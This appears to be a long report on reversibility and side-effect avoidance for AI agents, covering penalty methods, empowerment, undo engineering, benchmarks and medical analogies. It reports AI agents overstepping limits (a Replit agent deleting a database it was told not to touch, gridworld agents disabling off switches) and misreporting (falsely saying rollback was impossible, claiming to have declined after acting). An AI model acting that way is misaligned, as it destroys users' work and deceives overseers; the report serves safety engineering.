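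total reward = *R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| ÷ Σ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the highest score the agent could achieve on goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Suppose there are two other goals and the agent could score 10 on each after doing nothing. An action that lowers one of those scores to 4 changes the total by 6 out of 20, or 0.3. If λ is 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 0.3, or about 0.2.

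The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalised for gains as well as losses. If an agent is about to be switched off, disabling the switch would improve its prospects on almost every goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. However, Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making changes that people want.

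Turner and colleagues tested the method on five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. The full method achieved the best outcome in all five. Relative reachability failed the tests with the off switch and the rescued vase, but it used an inaction baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass with their design choices. Their successful agent had a perfect model of its environment, and a version that had to learn without that model disabled the off switch.

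More surprisingly, the other goals could be random. The researchers needed only five, generated without any reference to crates or people. Their explanation is that the same kinds of damage interfere with most goals, so protecting a few arbitrary ones also tends to protect the one the designer forgot.

A year later, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the method on SafeLife, a game in which cells on a large grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earned its reward by building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers measured the damage it did to green patterns that weren't part of the reward. This time they used just one other goal, which software derived from the agent's random exploration.

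| Task | Side effects, as a share of an unpenalised agent's | Task reward, compared with an unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

The agent caused fewer side effects in every task and earned less reward in only one. But a much cruder method, which penalized any difference from the starting state, prevented more side effects when the agent removed patterns or built among more green cells. The agent also earned less reward with the cruder method, and where new cells appeared at random, it wandered about and usually earned nothing. The more sophisticated method also needed careful tuning, because the agent stopped moving altogether when λ was large enough.

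Researchers have begun to adapt this penalty to language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the other goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller models, and adjusts the penalty's size according to how often things go wrong.

### Future tasks and learned estimates

In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar incentive from the idea that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. An agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. They gave the agent an extra reward for how well it could carry out an unknown next task, which was to reach a state chosen at random from all those someone might ask it to reach.

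On its own this reward encourages interference. If a person is eating, no later task can involve that food, so the agent does better by taking the food away. The researchers corrected this by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that had done nothing. For each possible task, the agent gets credit only for what both could achieve:

credit for task *i* = min(*V*ᵢ(*s*), *V*ᵢ(*s*′))

*V*ᵢ(*s*) is the value of the task when starting from *s*, which here equals the reachability of the target state. In the tenant's file example, the average credit is 0.90 for leaving the file in its folder, 0.83 for archiving it and 0.20 for deleting it. Compared with leaving the file in its folder, archiving loses 0.07 and deleting loses 0.70, which are exactly the relative reachability penalties. Krakovna and colleagues show that the two methods always give the same incentives when each action has only one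 possible result.

The future-task method was tested on gridworlds, including puzzles in which the agent collected coins and could get boxes stuck. An unpenalised agent caused two side effects per episode with two boxes and three with three boxes. Rewarding the agent for being able to return to the start made no difference, since collecting a coin already made that impossible. The exact future-task method caused no side effects with two boxes but ran out of memory with three, even though the board was far simpler than a real setting such as a housing office. A neural network that estimated the same values caused 0.53 side effects per episode with two boxes and 1.04 with three, a clear improvement on the unpenalised agent.

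In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn and colleagues avoided comparing all the states by training a network to put pairs of events in chronological order. If an intact vase always comes before a broken one, the change is probably irreversible. A door can be seen opening as well as closing, so that change is probably reversible. The network learns from recordings of what happened, without human labels. They tested agents that used these estimates in several tasks, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In simple tasks, the agents learned to cause no side effects.

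*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises this method for judging events within a fixed window of time, which can miss reversals that take longer, and for applying one threshold to every situation. It proposes that the agent estimate reversibility from experience as it acts, and adds an explicit step for returning to an earlier state. A network that learns from what usually happens can also misjudge individual cases. If most tenants get a stopped benefit restored, the network may treat stopping benefits as reversible even for a tenant who can't manage an appeal.

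### The bucket of water

All of these methods require someone to decide when two states count as the same. In *Reversible changes*, Armstrong (2019) argued that this decision requires knowing what people value.

He imagined a robot whose fastest route goes through a shallow pool, with a bucket of water in its way. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If the robot kicks the bucket into the pool, can anyone reverse this?

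When a robot empties a bucket of water into a pool, the same physical action can be easy, hard or impossible to reverse, depending on what people value about the water. If they care only about having a bucket of water, someone can refill it from the pool. If a factory needs that exact balance of salts, restoring it will take a lot of work. If the water is from the last bath that someone's husband took before he died, nobody can restore it.

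Armstrong argued that the robot can't always go round the bucket to be safe, because almost every action irreversibly changes something that someone could conceivably care about, and a robot that avoided all such changes would do nothing. Sometimes it has to kick the bucket, for instance when the water is worthless and the robot is rushing to put out a fire.

In reply to Armstrong's post, Turner objected that attainable utility preservation was meant to stop an agent from taking away people's power to direct it, not to identify which changes people mind, and that literal reversibility hardly matters for that purpose. A commenter, michaelcohen, suggested that random goals might capture some of the value anyway, since a carefully balanced mixture is useful for more purposes and harder to recreate. This might protect the factory's water but not the widow's, which has no practical use.

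Krakovna accepted that a measure with no information about human preferences can't distinguish the cases. She suggested that designers could lower the weight on the penalty when the task is urgent and give more weight to things that people seem to value, judging partly from how they have arranged their surroundings. Armstrong agreed, concluding that such methods need information about some human preferences but not all.

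This seems right, and it raises the question of whose preferences the designer of an AI intervention should use. A council may regard a sapling as an adequate replacement for an old street tree when the residents do not. The example of the tenant's file also rests on an unstated judgement of this kind. Its four states record where the file is but not whether a neighbour has read it, so an agent that showed the neighbour the file and then put it back would incur no penalty.

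### Measuring other people's options

The methods so far measure what the *agent* can still do, which can be a poor guide to what anyone else can do. In the file example, suppose the tenant can move the file between the folder and the archive but can't access the bin. Once the agent puts the file in the bin, the tenant can't move it back to either place. Calculated for the tenant, the penalty is (1 + 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.475, ten times the agent's figure and the same as for permanent deletion. A designer who calculates reachability from the agent's permissions will miss most of the harm.

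Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, included other people directly. When their agent finishes its task, it receives an additional reward based on how well others can expect to do from the state it leaves behind:

final reward = α₁ × own reward + α₂ × expected value to others

The formula omits a discount for later rewards. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much weight the agent gives to itself and to others. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested this approach in a gridworld where two agents each need to build a box in a factory with only one key. In a version where both agents act at the same time, the first receives a share of the second's reward as they act, and α₁ is 1.

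| Weight on the other agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Uses the key, then returns it | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key, which spares the second agent a loss of 90. It therefore returns the key when 90 × α₂ is greater than 1, which means α₂ must be above 1/90, or about 0.011. If it lets the second agent go first, it loses 8 points and the second agent gains 8, so this is worthwhile only when α₂ is above 1. A very small weight on other people can prevent a large harm when keeping their options open requires little sacrifice. Protecting much of what the gym customer lost might also have required little sacrifice.

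A large weight can cause new problems. In another example, one agent is very upset when others walk through its garden. If the acting agent gives that neighbour a weight of 10, it loses 50 points building a fence that forces a third agent to take a longer route. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried a reward that counts only harm, so that the agent gains nothing by improving on the starting state. When several agents wanted a doll in different places, an agent with this reward left it where it was, because moving it closer to most of them would have moved it further from one.

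The reward for avoiding harm is probably best for an agent that affects people who never asked for its help. But all versions need estimates of what those people want and can do, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume the agent already has. They also acknowledge that scores for different people may not be comparable, and that an agent may avoid finishing its task if finishing triggers a penalty. Fixed estimates are also little use if the system changes what people want.

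### Human empowerment

Empowerment research tries to measure people's options without knowing their goals. Empowerment is the amount of control that someone's actions have over what happens next:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*′)

*I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing the action *A* reveals about the later state *S*′. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose between actions. When each action has only one possible result, this maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the person can bring about. A tenant who can choose between four repair dates has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the agent fixes the date, so that the tenant's choice makes no difference, the tenant's empowerment falls to log₂ 1 = 0.

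Empowerment is an attractive measure when a deployer doesn't know people's goals, but it counts options without regard to which ones they are. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that replaces the sushi on the belt with a vase. The range of possible outcomes may be as large as before, so empowerment need not fall. An agent that deleted a family's photographs and gave them an equally flexible photo editor might also score well. Empowerment therefore can't substitute for restoration, which requires getting back a particular thing.

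*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part based on a wrong guess. The researchers wanted an assistant that writes the predictable parts and stops when the programmer has a decision to make.

The researchers took programs written by people and cut each one off at a random point. A language model then estimated how likely the next pieces of text were, and the researchers kept the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the next four pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The running products are 0.9, 0.81, 0.65 and 0.19, so with a threshold of 0.5 the continuation ends after the third piece. The assistant trained on many such examples and learned to stop at about the point where the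 text became hard to predict.

In a study with 18 people, 78 percent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31 percent more often and later deleted 26 percent fewer of the characters they had accepted. In tests with a simulated programmer, the success rate on difficult problems was on average 192 percent higher than with an assistant trained in the ordinary way on the same kind of data.

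The fall in deletions is the most relevant result for reversal, because it suggests people had less to undo. But 18 people is a small sample, and a programmer can delete an unwanted suggestion with a keystroke. The method also uses the predictability of text as a substitute for measuring what people can do afterwards, and there is no obvious equivalent for an agent that cancels bookings or stops payments. The assistant empowers its user, and giving Andrew more control over the gym's booking system would have made things worse for the stranger on the waiting list.

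It also matters whose empowerment a study measures. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates how much the agents themselves can steer events, as an indicator of their capability. Training an agent to increase that figure would not protect the people it affects, and might well encourage it to take control from them.

### Written rules

AI companies also describe in ordinary language how their models should treat irreversible actions. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, warns them against causing severe or irreversible harm even when someone asks for it. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long autonomous tasks, so the constitution encourages the models to keep working where they can, for instance by making their choices clear and reversible, but to take special care over destructive actions. Pausing for human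 confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before such an action.

One aim of the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* is to prevent serious harm to users "or others", which covers affected people who never use the model. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models acting as agents should fill in details missing from their instructions while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

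Written rules have an advantage over penalties in cases like Armstrong's bucket. If a language model reads that the water came from a dead husband's last bath, it can infer that nobody could replace it, even if no designer assigned a weight to that state. It can also recognise that closing the door is helpful and that putting the vase back on the belt is not. But it can make such inferences only from what it knows, and it can't tell where the water came from by looking at the bucket.

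Unlike λ or β, a rule also doesn't set how much weight the model gives to caution, and models don't always follow rules. The agent that deleted the PocketOS database and the one that removed a stranger from the gym's waiting list were both running on Claude models. Two incidents don't show how often models break rules, and the software around the models may have contributed. Tests that present many agents with irreversible steps can give a better estimate of the rate.

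A model that always paused before an irreversible action might still ask the wrong person for permission. In the gym case, the agent would have asked Andrew, who had little to lose and might have said yes. A deployer can write a more specific rule, such as one that forbids an agent from cancelling another person's booking unless that person agrees.

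## Building the undo and checking that it works

An agent will sometimes change the wrong thing, whatever its aims and rules. How much people can then restore depends largely on the software around the agent. Engineers have to build most of that software before the agent acts, because many actions destroy the information needed to reverse them.

Suppose a housing association's AI agent notices that a tenant often pays her rent late. Without asking her, it switches her rent from £520 a month to £120 a week, which comes to the same £6,240 a year. The switch takes four steps, and each has a compensating action.

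| Step | Compensating action | What may remain once others have acted |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enter the weekly plan in the rent ledger | Enter the monthly plan again | A colleague has based a repayment agreement on the weekly plan |
| 2. Replace the monthly direct debit with a weekly one | Set up the monthly debit again | The bank takes days to do it, and she misses a monthly payment |
| 3. Send the new dates to the council's benefits office | Send a correction | The office has already moved its own payments |
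| 4. Collect the first £120 | Refund £120 | Her payment to a childminder has bounced, and the childminder has given away the place |

If nobody else has responded to the change, the second column is enough. Because the losses in the third column build up over time, much of the engineering consists of catching the mistake early or holding back the later steps.

### Saving the old state

A snapshot is a copy of a state that engineers save before an action so that they can restore it. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that saves a snapshot of the files in an agent's workspace at every step. To go back, the software compares the current files with a snapshot, deletes any that the snapshot lacks and restores the rest. This removes files the agent has created since the snapshot, but presumably also any that a colleague has added. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy similarly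 erased a colleague's edits. The method covers only the files the software tracks.

Copying only this tenant's plan is safer than copying the whole ledger, because restoring the plan leaves other tenants' later payments in place. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026), Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends that agents leave critical changes to a fixed script. The script carries out known steps, logs them and writes an "undo file" containing the original state or the exact operation that would restore it.

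*CoAgent* (2026) builds the copy into every tool. One part of the tool saves what the undo will need, the next makes the change, and the last reverses it. For a command that deletes a database, the first part saves the structure and all the rows, since nobody could reconstruct them from the command. CoAgent is meant to let several agents work at once without spoiling each other's work, so it discards the saved information once an agent's session is complete. But the tenant may first notice the weekly plan on a bank statement five weeks later. A deployer should therefore decide how long to keep the copy based on how long affected people take to discover mistakes.

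Snapshots of the association's own systems don't include the bank's or the benefits office's records. After step 2, restoring only the ledger could make things worse, because the bank would keep collecting £120 a week from a tenant whose ledger showed £520 a month.

### Trying out the change

The agent can first make the change in a copy of the ledger, where a separate program checks the result. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this approach to a whole task. The agent's work takes effect only if it meets the task's conditions. Otherwise, the software rolls it back or compensates for it. A useful condition here is that the yearly rent stays the same. If the agent divided the monthly rent of £520 by four, it would charge £130 a week, or £6,760 a year, and the check would catch the extra £520.

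The trial would not catch a plan that adds up but doesn't suit the tenant. If her wages arrive once a month, the last weekly collections before payday may fail every month, and the ledger doesn't show when she gets paid. The copy also doesn't include the bank or the benefits office, so a successful trial is evidence mainly about step 1.

A preview for a person can fill some of this gap. CJ Combs, a consultant interviewed by IT Brew, added one to an agent that schedules sales meetings. It shows the user the proposed meeting and asks them to confirm it. Only the salesperson sees the preview, so it helps them more than a stranger who would get the wrong invitation. For the payment plan, the tenant is the person who can spot the problem with payday.

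### Holding back the later steps

The association can enter the weekly plan as a draft and postpone the three steps that reach outsiders. It can also put the most damaging step last, which is why the agent in the example collects money only after everything else is in place. Similarly, CoAgent blocks tools whose effects cannot be reversed, such as those that send external mail or make payments, until every agent earlier in the order has finished.

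Combs used a holding area for a cleaning company whose agent files job-completion forms. The agent decides whether each form updates an old record or needs a new one, and a mistake can overwrite a good record and affect what people are paid. A second agent now places new records in temporary storage and alerts an employee, who can undo mistakes. The delay works because someone checks the records during it. If the association held its draft for two weeks without anyone checking it, the tenant would get the same bad plan later.

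A fixed delay for every action would also be tiresome. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose pausing an agent only when it lacks something specific: a required detail, confirmation of a fact it relies on, or authority for a high-impact step. Each pause comes with a statement of what is missing and leads to a question, a limited check or a handover to a person. They argue that policy should define "high impact" for particular tools, rather than leaving the model to infer it from a request's wording. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios, their software blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions and remained usable in 75 to 92 percent of the authorised scenarios. Roughly one in ten hazardous actions still got through, so pausing can't replace the ability to undo an action.

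### Undoing the steps in reverse order

Once the agent has acted outside the association, someone or something has to offset the steps one by one. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga*, a long task that engineers split into small steps, each with its own compensating action. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt it to groups of AI agents. If the steps are T₁ to Tₙ and their compensating actions are C₁ to Cₙ, the full sequence with its reversal is

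T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, Cₙ, …, C₂, C₁

If step Tⱼ fails, the software runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁. It skips Cⱼ because a failed step should have changed nothing. For example, if the bank refuses to collect the first £120 (T₄), the software sends the benefits office a correction (C₃), restores the monthly debit (C₂), then restores the ledger (C₁). It works backwards because restoring the ledger first would create a mismatch between the ledger and the bank.

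SagaLLM also records which steps depend on which others, so that a cancelled flight can trigger a hotel cancellation. The record can't include dependencies that the system has no information about. If the tenant has moved her childminder's payment to another day to fit the weekly plan, the association's software won't move it back. Chang and Geng evaluated SagaLLM on planning problems, including travel for a Thanksgiving dinner, so their results aren't evidence about compensation in dealings with real banks. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents' actions interleave, reversing one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

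The rule about failed steps can cause harm when a step succeeds but its confirmation gets lost. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that an error message alone doesn't prove that nothing happened. Suppose the bank takes the £120 but its reply never arrives. The software treats T₄ as a failure, skips the refund and leaves the tenant £120 short. If the agent retries the payment instead, she pays twice.

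In *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), agents running on two small open models completed 83.5 percent of trials under normal conditions. When the researchers suppressed a confirmation, the agents recovered in only 46.7 percent of the trials they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply retried duplicated an outside effect in 53 percent of trials.

The usual remedy is to attach the same unique reference to both attempts, so that the receiving service can recognise and ignore the second. In three of the 12 test workflows, the services checked these references, and the agents recovered every time with no duplicates. In five others, the receiving service did nothing to prevent a repeat, and retrying duplicated the effect in every trial, with or without a reference. References will therefore protect the association only if its bank checks them. If the bank doesn't, the agent should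 look up whether the money has moved before it retries or starts compensating.

### Notice and a period for objections

The tenant can object only if she knows about the change, and she has to know early enough for staff to reverse it before any money is taken. Suppose the association posts a letter on day 0. It arrives on day 3, she opens it and phones on day 8, and staff take four days to act, so the reversal happens on day 12. If the agent collects the first £120 on day 10, the reversal is two days late.

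The association could hold all the outside steps until day 14. It could also make her phone call freeze them automatically, so that her objection on day 8 would stop even a collection on day 10. The freeze is probably the better choice, because it protects her from delays she can't control. The association needs both if some tenants take longer than ten days to respond.

The letter should give the date of each step and explain what will become harder to reverse after it. It should also offer a way to object that doesn't go through the agent, since the agent may have misunderstood the case. Silence is weak evidence of agreement, because a tenant who hasn't replied may be in hospital or may never have received the letter. Since this change is optional, the association could keep the monthly plan until she accepts the new one. Going ahead after a set delay if she hasn't replied makes more sense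 for changes where waiting for her answer would hurt her. Any legal right to contest the decision may last well beyond the association's deadline.

### What the agent has stored

After a complete reversal, the agent may still have a note in its memory that this tenant pays late and that a weekly plan suits her. It could read the note next month and move her to the weekly plan again.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works relevant to agents that keep information from one session to the next. It links 269 of them to retrieving stored information, 66 to forgetting it and only 27 to any kind of rollback, the rarest capability in the survey. The count of 27 combines restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and reversing an outside effect such as a payment. Ding and colleagues think it almost certainly overstates how many works can reverse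 outside effects, the kind of rollback that matters most to affected people.

Deletion has a similar weakness. Many systems remove an entry from one index but leave summaries and other copies that the agent derived from it. If the agent has condensed the tenant's file into "unreliable payer", deleting the file leaves that judgement in place. Engineers can prevent this by recording where each stored item came from, what the agent derived from it and which actions relied on it. They have to start recording before anything goes wrong, because without a record of which actions relied on a false note, nobody can list the actions to reverse.

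Removing someone's data is hardest when a developer has used it to train a model. Training spreads what the model learns across its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so an engineer can't delete a fact about a tenant the way they would delete a row from a table. Editing the weights can disturb other things the model has learned. Some newer systems put what they learn into small add-on modules, which keeps a bad update out of the main model. But if the module also holds what the system learned from other tenants, discarding the module deletes that too.

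In this part of their survey, Ding and colleagues found no system that could trace a behaviour to the update that caused it and reverse that update without retraining. Retraining without the person's data is still the dependable method, but few deployers will do it for one tenant. Machine unlearning researchers are looking for cheaper methods, but it is hard to verify that one has worked, because a model that no longer repeats the tenant's name may still retain something it learned from her file. A deployer that wants to honour later removal requests should therefore keep personal facts in a database that the agent consults, instead of training on them.

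### What agents do with a doubtful record

All these devices help more if agents notice problems, stop and report them. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests such as cancelling a flight reservation for Sophia Silva. In some runs, two reservations matched the name, and the researchers varied how much of this the search tool revealed. They tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent went ahead.

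| Matching records | What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | Only the first record | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | The first record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

When the newest models had any sign of a second record, they opened it and did not act. When the search returned only the first match, they acted almost as often as when only one record existed. Better models can't fix this. Zhao and colleagues prove that if nothing an agent can read distinguishes the two situations, it must act equally often in both until it asks a question.

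They then added a second customer with the same name and zip code to tasks in a standard customer-service test. When the lookup tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of 1,131 conversations, mostly without questioning whose account it was. Two of the newest models, tested on only 40 of the 87 tasks, did so in about one conversation in five. The person harmed was not part of the conversation, like the customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list.

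A different lookup tool solved the problem by withholding every account until the user gave a street address that matched one of them. Agents then could not change the wrong account as long as the user told the truth, and they completed about as many tasks as when there had been only one such customer. Returning both accounts was much less effective, and led agents to reveal one customer's details to the other in nearly a third of conversations.

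In a smaller test, Zhao and colleagues told 13 earlier agents that an action was reversible and gave them a tool for restoring the record. This made agents that had previously held back act more often. But of the 12 that acted after seeing a count of two, 11 mentioned the other record in at most half of the runs in which they acted. This is the most worrying result for anyone building an undo, because the user often had no reason to ask for a reversal. The newest models were not in this test and may do better. A deployer can still avoid relying on the agent by having separate software send a notice whenever a reversible action runs.

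### Stopping and repairing

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, looked more broadly at whether agents stop when they should. They built 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but not the other, because a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, makes going ahead wrong. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0.

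The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent, and the average was 45.7 percent. Agents were no more reliable at holding back when a task would change something than when it was only a request for information. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory.

An agent acted and then claimed to have declined in 115 runs, or 2.6 percent of those in which it should have held back. This is rare but especially bad for reversal, because a user who believes nothing happened won't look for an undo. All 17 models are older than those that did so well in Zhao and colleagues' study, so current rates may be lower.

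Agents are also poor at repairing errors. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in ordinary test tasks, restored the situation just after each one and let other models continue. A complete recovery meant fixing the error, finishing the task and, where there was a user, telling them about the error. The best of 12 models, GPT-6.1 sol, recovered completely in 16 percent of its runs without help and in 27 percent with a repair plan. Some of the errors had no known fix, but even where a fix had already been shown to work, the model recovered completely in only 54 percent of runs with a plan.

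Telling most models that they had made an error, or where they had made it, hardly helped. In the tasks with a simulated user, GPT-6.1 sol mentioned the error in 74 percent of its runs without a plan, while no other model did so in more than 6 percent. Models could also complete a task without repairing the error. In one set of tasks, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, including some with a duplicate payment.

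Dokme and colleagues also looked for the exact moment when an error became impossible to correct. In all nine cases where they could identify it, that moment was the erroneous action itself. Faster repair would not have helped in those cases, but holding the action back might have.

### Deleted data and who got it back

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with an agent from the company Replit when the agent deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. It then told him that a rollback was impossible, as Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back. A Replit spokesperson told IT Brew that the agent had made up its answer, and that the company had since made sure the agent searched Replit's documentation before advising users. A more trusting customer might have given up on data that Replit could restore.

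A few days later, Vanlightly came across a case in which Google's Gemini CLI agent had lost a user's files. The agent tried to create a folder, failed, and carried on as if it had succeeded. It then moved the files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it looked for the files in that same folder. Vanlightly concludes that recovery may need to be independent of the agent, because whatever caused its first mistake can cause another during recovery. This seems right, and is a good reason to keep logs and backups where the agent can read but not change them.

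After restoring PocketOS's database in April 2026, the cloud host Railway changed the command the agent had used so that deletion is no longer immediate, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Earlier that month, another Railway customer had asked for help on the company's support forum after losing a database volume. An employee replied in the thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions through the website's dashboard, so there was no grace period for deletions by software, which can delete things much faster than a person can. The thread doesn't show whether the disaster backups that saved PocketOS could have saved this customer's data.

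### A test plan

A deployer can find many of these faults by rehearsing reversals on test accounts before the agent touches real ones. Sah and colleagues list five points at which a step can fail: before the change, during it, after it but before confirmation arrives, after confirmation but before the agent records it, and during the compensation. The rehearsals below cover the most serious of these for the payment plan, as well as faults that other studies found.

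| Rehearsal | Set-up | Passes only if |
|---|---|---|
| Later changes | After all four steps, a colleague adds a repayment agreement and another tenant pays rent | The monthly plan returns and both later entries survive |
| Lost confirmation | The test bank takes £120 but sends no reply | The tenant pays no more than once and gets the money back |
| Broken undo | The benefits office's system goes down halfway through the reversal | Collections stop, and a named employee gets an alert |
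| Same name | Two tenants share a name and postcode | The other tenant's account stays the same, and nobody sees her details |
| No agent | Testers switch the agent off | Staff can reverse the plan from the logs and saved copies |
| Relapse | The agent keeps working for a month after the reversal | It does not apply the weekly plan again |

The relapse test, which checks whether a corrected error comes back, is easy to forget. When Dokme and colleagues' software corrected an error and handed the task back to an agent, the agent undid the correction at least once in 20 of 180 runs.

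Testers should time each reversal from the moment the tenant learns of the change, and compare the result with the date when the first outsider will act. They should look at the slowest cases as well as the average. If nine reversals take two days each and the tenth takes 40, the average is under six days, but the tenth tenant has made weekly payments for more than a month.

Employees who know the system are poor judges of whether others can use it. The association should recruit tenants, including some who don't use the internet or don't read English well, and have them try the undo with only the letter that an affected tenant would get. If someone gives up, that attempt counts as a failure, even if the undo would have worked.

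Testing with a small group will reveal confusing letters and unanswered phones, but it can't establish how many people will succeed. If 17 of 20 tenants manage to reverse the plan, the success rate is 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 64 to 95 percent. That interval is too wide to show whether the undo meets a threshold like the 82 percent in the electricity tariff example. For a better estimate, the association has to keep counting successes and failures after launch. It should also phone a random sample of the tenants who never objected, to find out how many wanted their old plan back but didn't know they could ask.

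## Deciding whether to grant a request for reversal

Even when a deployer can reverse an intervention, a person still has to decide whether to grant a request to do so. Most requests are easy. If an agent has entered the wrong address for a tenant, the deployer should restore the right one. A request is harder when the reversal would apparently leave the person worse off or come at someone else's expense, or when the intervention may have changed what the person wants.

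Doctors have the most experience with the first two difficulties because patients sometimes ask them for elective removal, which means taking out an implant without a medical need.

### Ending one intervention by performing another

Hansson (2021), in *The ethics of explantation*, explains why doctors disagree about requests to remove an implant. Patients who are capable of making the decision may refuse a treatment or end one that has already begun, and doctors should not perform interventions that harm their patients. These principles rarely conflict when the treatment is a pill, because the patient can stop taking it. Removing an implant requires an operation, which is itself a new intervention. If that operation would harm the patient, the doctor cannot both respect the patient's choice and avoid doing harm.

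Hansson thinks no general rule resolves this, so doctors have to weigh the two principles in each case, and the result depends on what is at stake. At the extreme, removing an artificial heart at the patient's request would amount to killing the patient, which in many countries can be a crime even with consent. To make such conflicts rarer, he suggests that doctors who can foresee refusing to remove a device should tell the patient before implanting it.

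That advice applies directly to AI systems, but the dilemma is often milder for them. A surgeon can seldom avoid the harm of another operation, whereas a company can silence an app's prompts without doing anything new to the user. When reversal does require a new change, the risk of harm usually affects how to make the change, not whether to make it. Suppose the tenant whom an agent moved to weekly rent has paid three instalments of £120 and asks to return to the monthly plan the day before £520 falls due. If staff simply restore the old plan, she pays £880 within a month. They can avoid this by crediting the £360 she has already paid.

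### Two patients who insisted

Hansson describes a woman who wanted her cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the hearing nerve, removed from one ear to strengthen her identity as a member of Deaf culture. Her doctors offered to switch it off, or to remove only part of it so that she could have another one later, but neither offer satisfied her. They told her that full removal would make a new implant in that ear impossible, and that bone growth ruled out an implant in the other ear. She did not change her mind, and after long consultations, surgeons removed the device in a fairly uncomplicated operation. Hansson notes that the decision might have been different for an implant that was more dangerous to remove, such as one in the brainstem.

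The other patient had an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart when its rhythm becomes dangerous. He wanted it removed because he thought it was unattractive and did not believe he needed it. In *The Curious Case of the De-ICD*, Pullman and Hodgkinson describe how their hospital's ethics service responded. Staff told him that the device had saved his life at least twice, and that without it he would almost certainly have a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years. They judged him competent to decide, but spent more than eight months trying to change his mind, at times aggressively by their own account. He held firm, and surgeons removed the device.

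Four months later his heart stopped. According to Hansson, someone nearby could help immediately, and intensive care saved him. He then demanded a new defibrillator and got one.

In *Reason, Emotion, and Implanted Devices*, the paediatrician and bioethicist John Lantos argues that the doctors should have trusted their unease. He says that the patient made a bad decision and came to regret it, and that other people had to bear part of the cost of his care. The decision does look bad even without hindsight, because the doctors had firmly predicted what would happen. But Lantos doesn't explain what the doctors should have done with a competent man who was still asking after eight months.

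A third case had a better outcome. Romanò (2024), in *Implantable cardioverter defibrillator explantation upon patient request*, describes a young man with a heart-muscle disease whose doctors had given him a defibrillator as a precaution. Two years later he began asking to have it removed because he could not tolerate living with it. Psychological evaluation found no specific disorder. The doctors removed the device seven years after implanting it, and he is alive and in good health. Neither his survival nor the other man's cardiac arrest proves whether it is right to make or grant such a request, because a fair judgement has to rest on what the patient and the doctors knew at the time.

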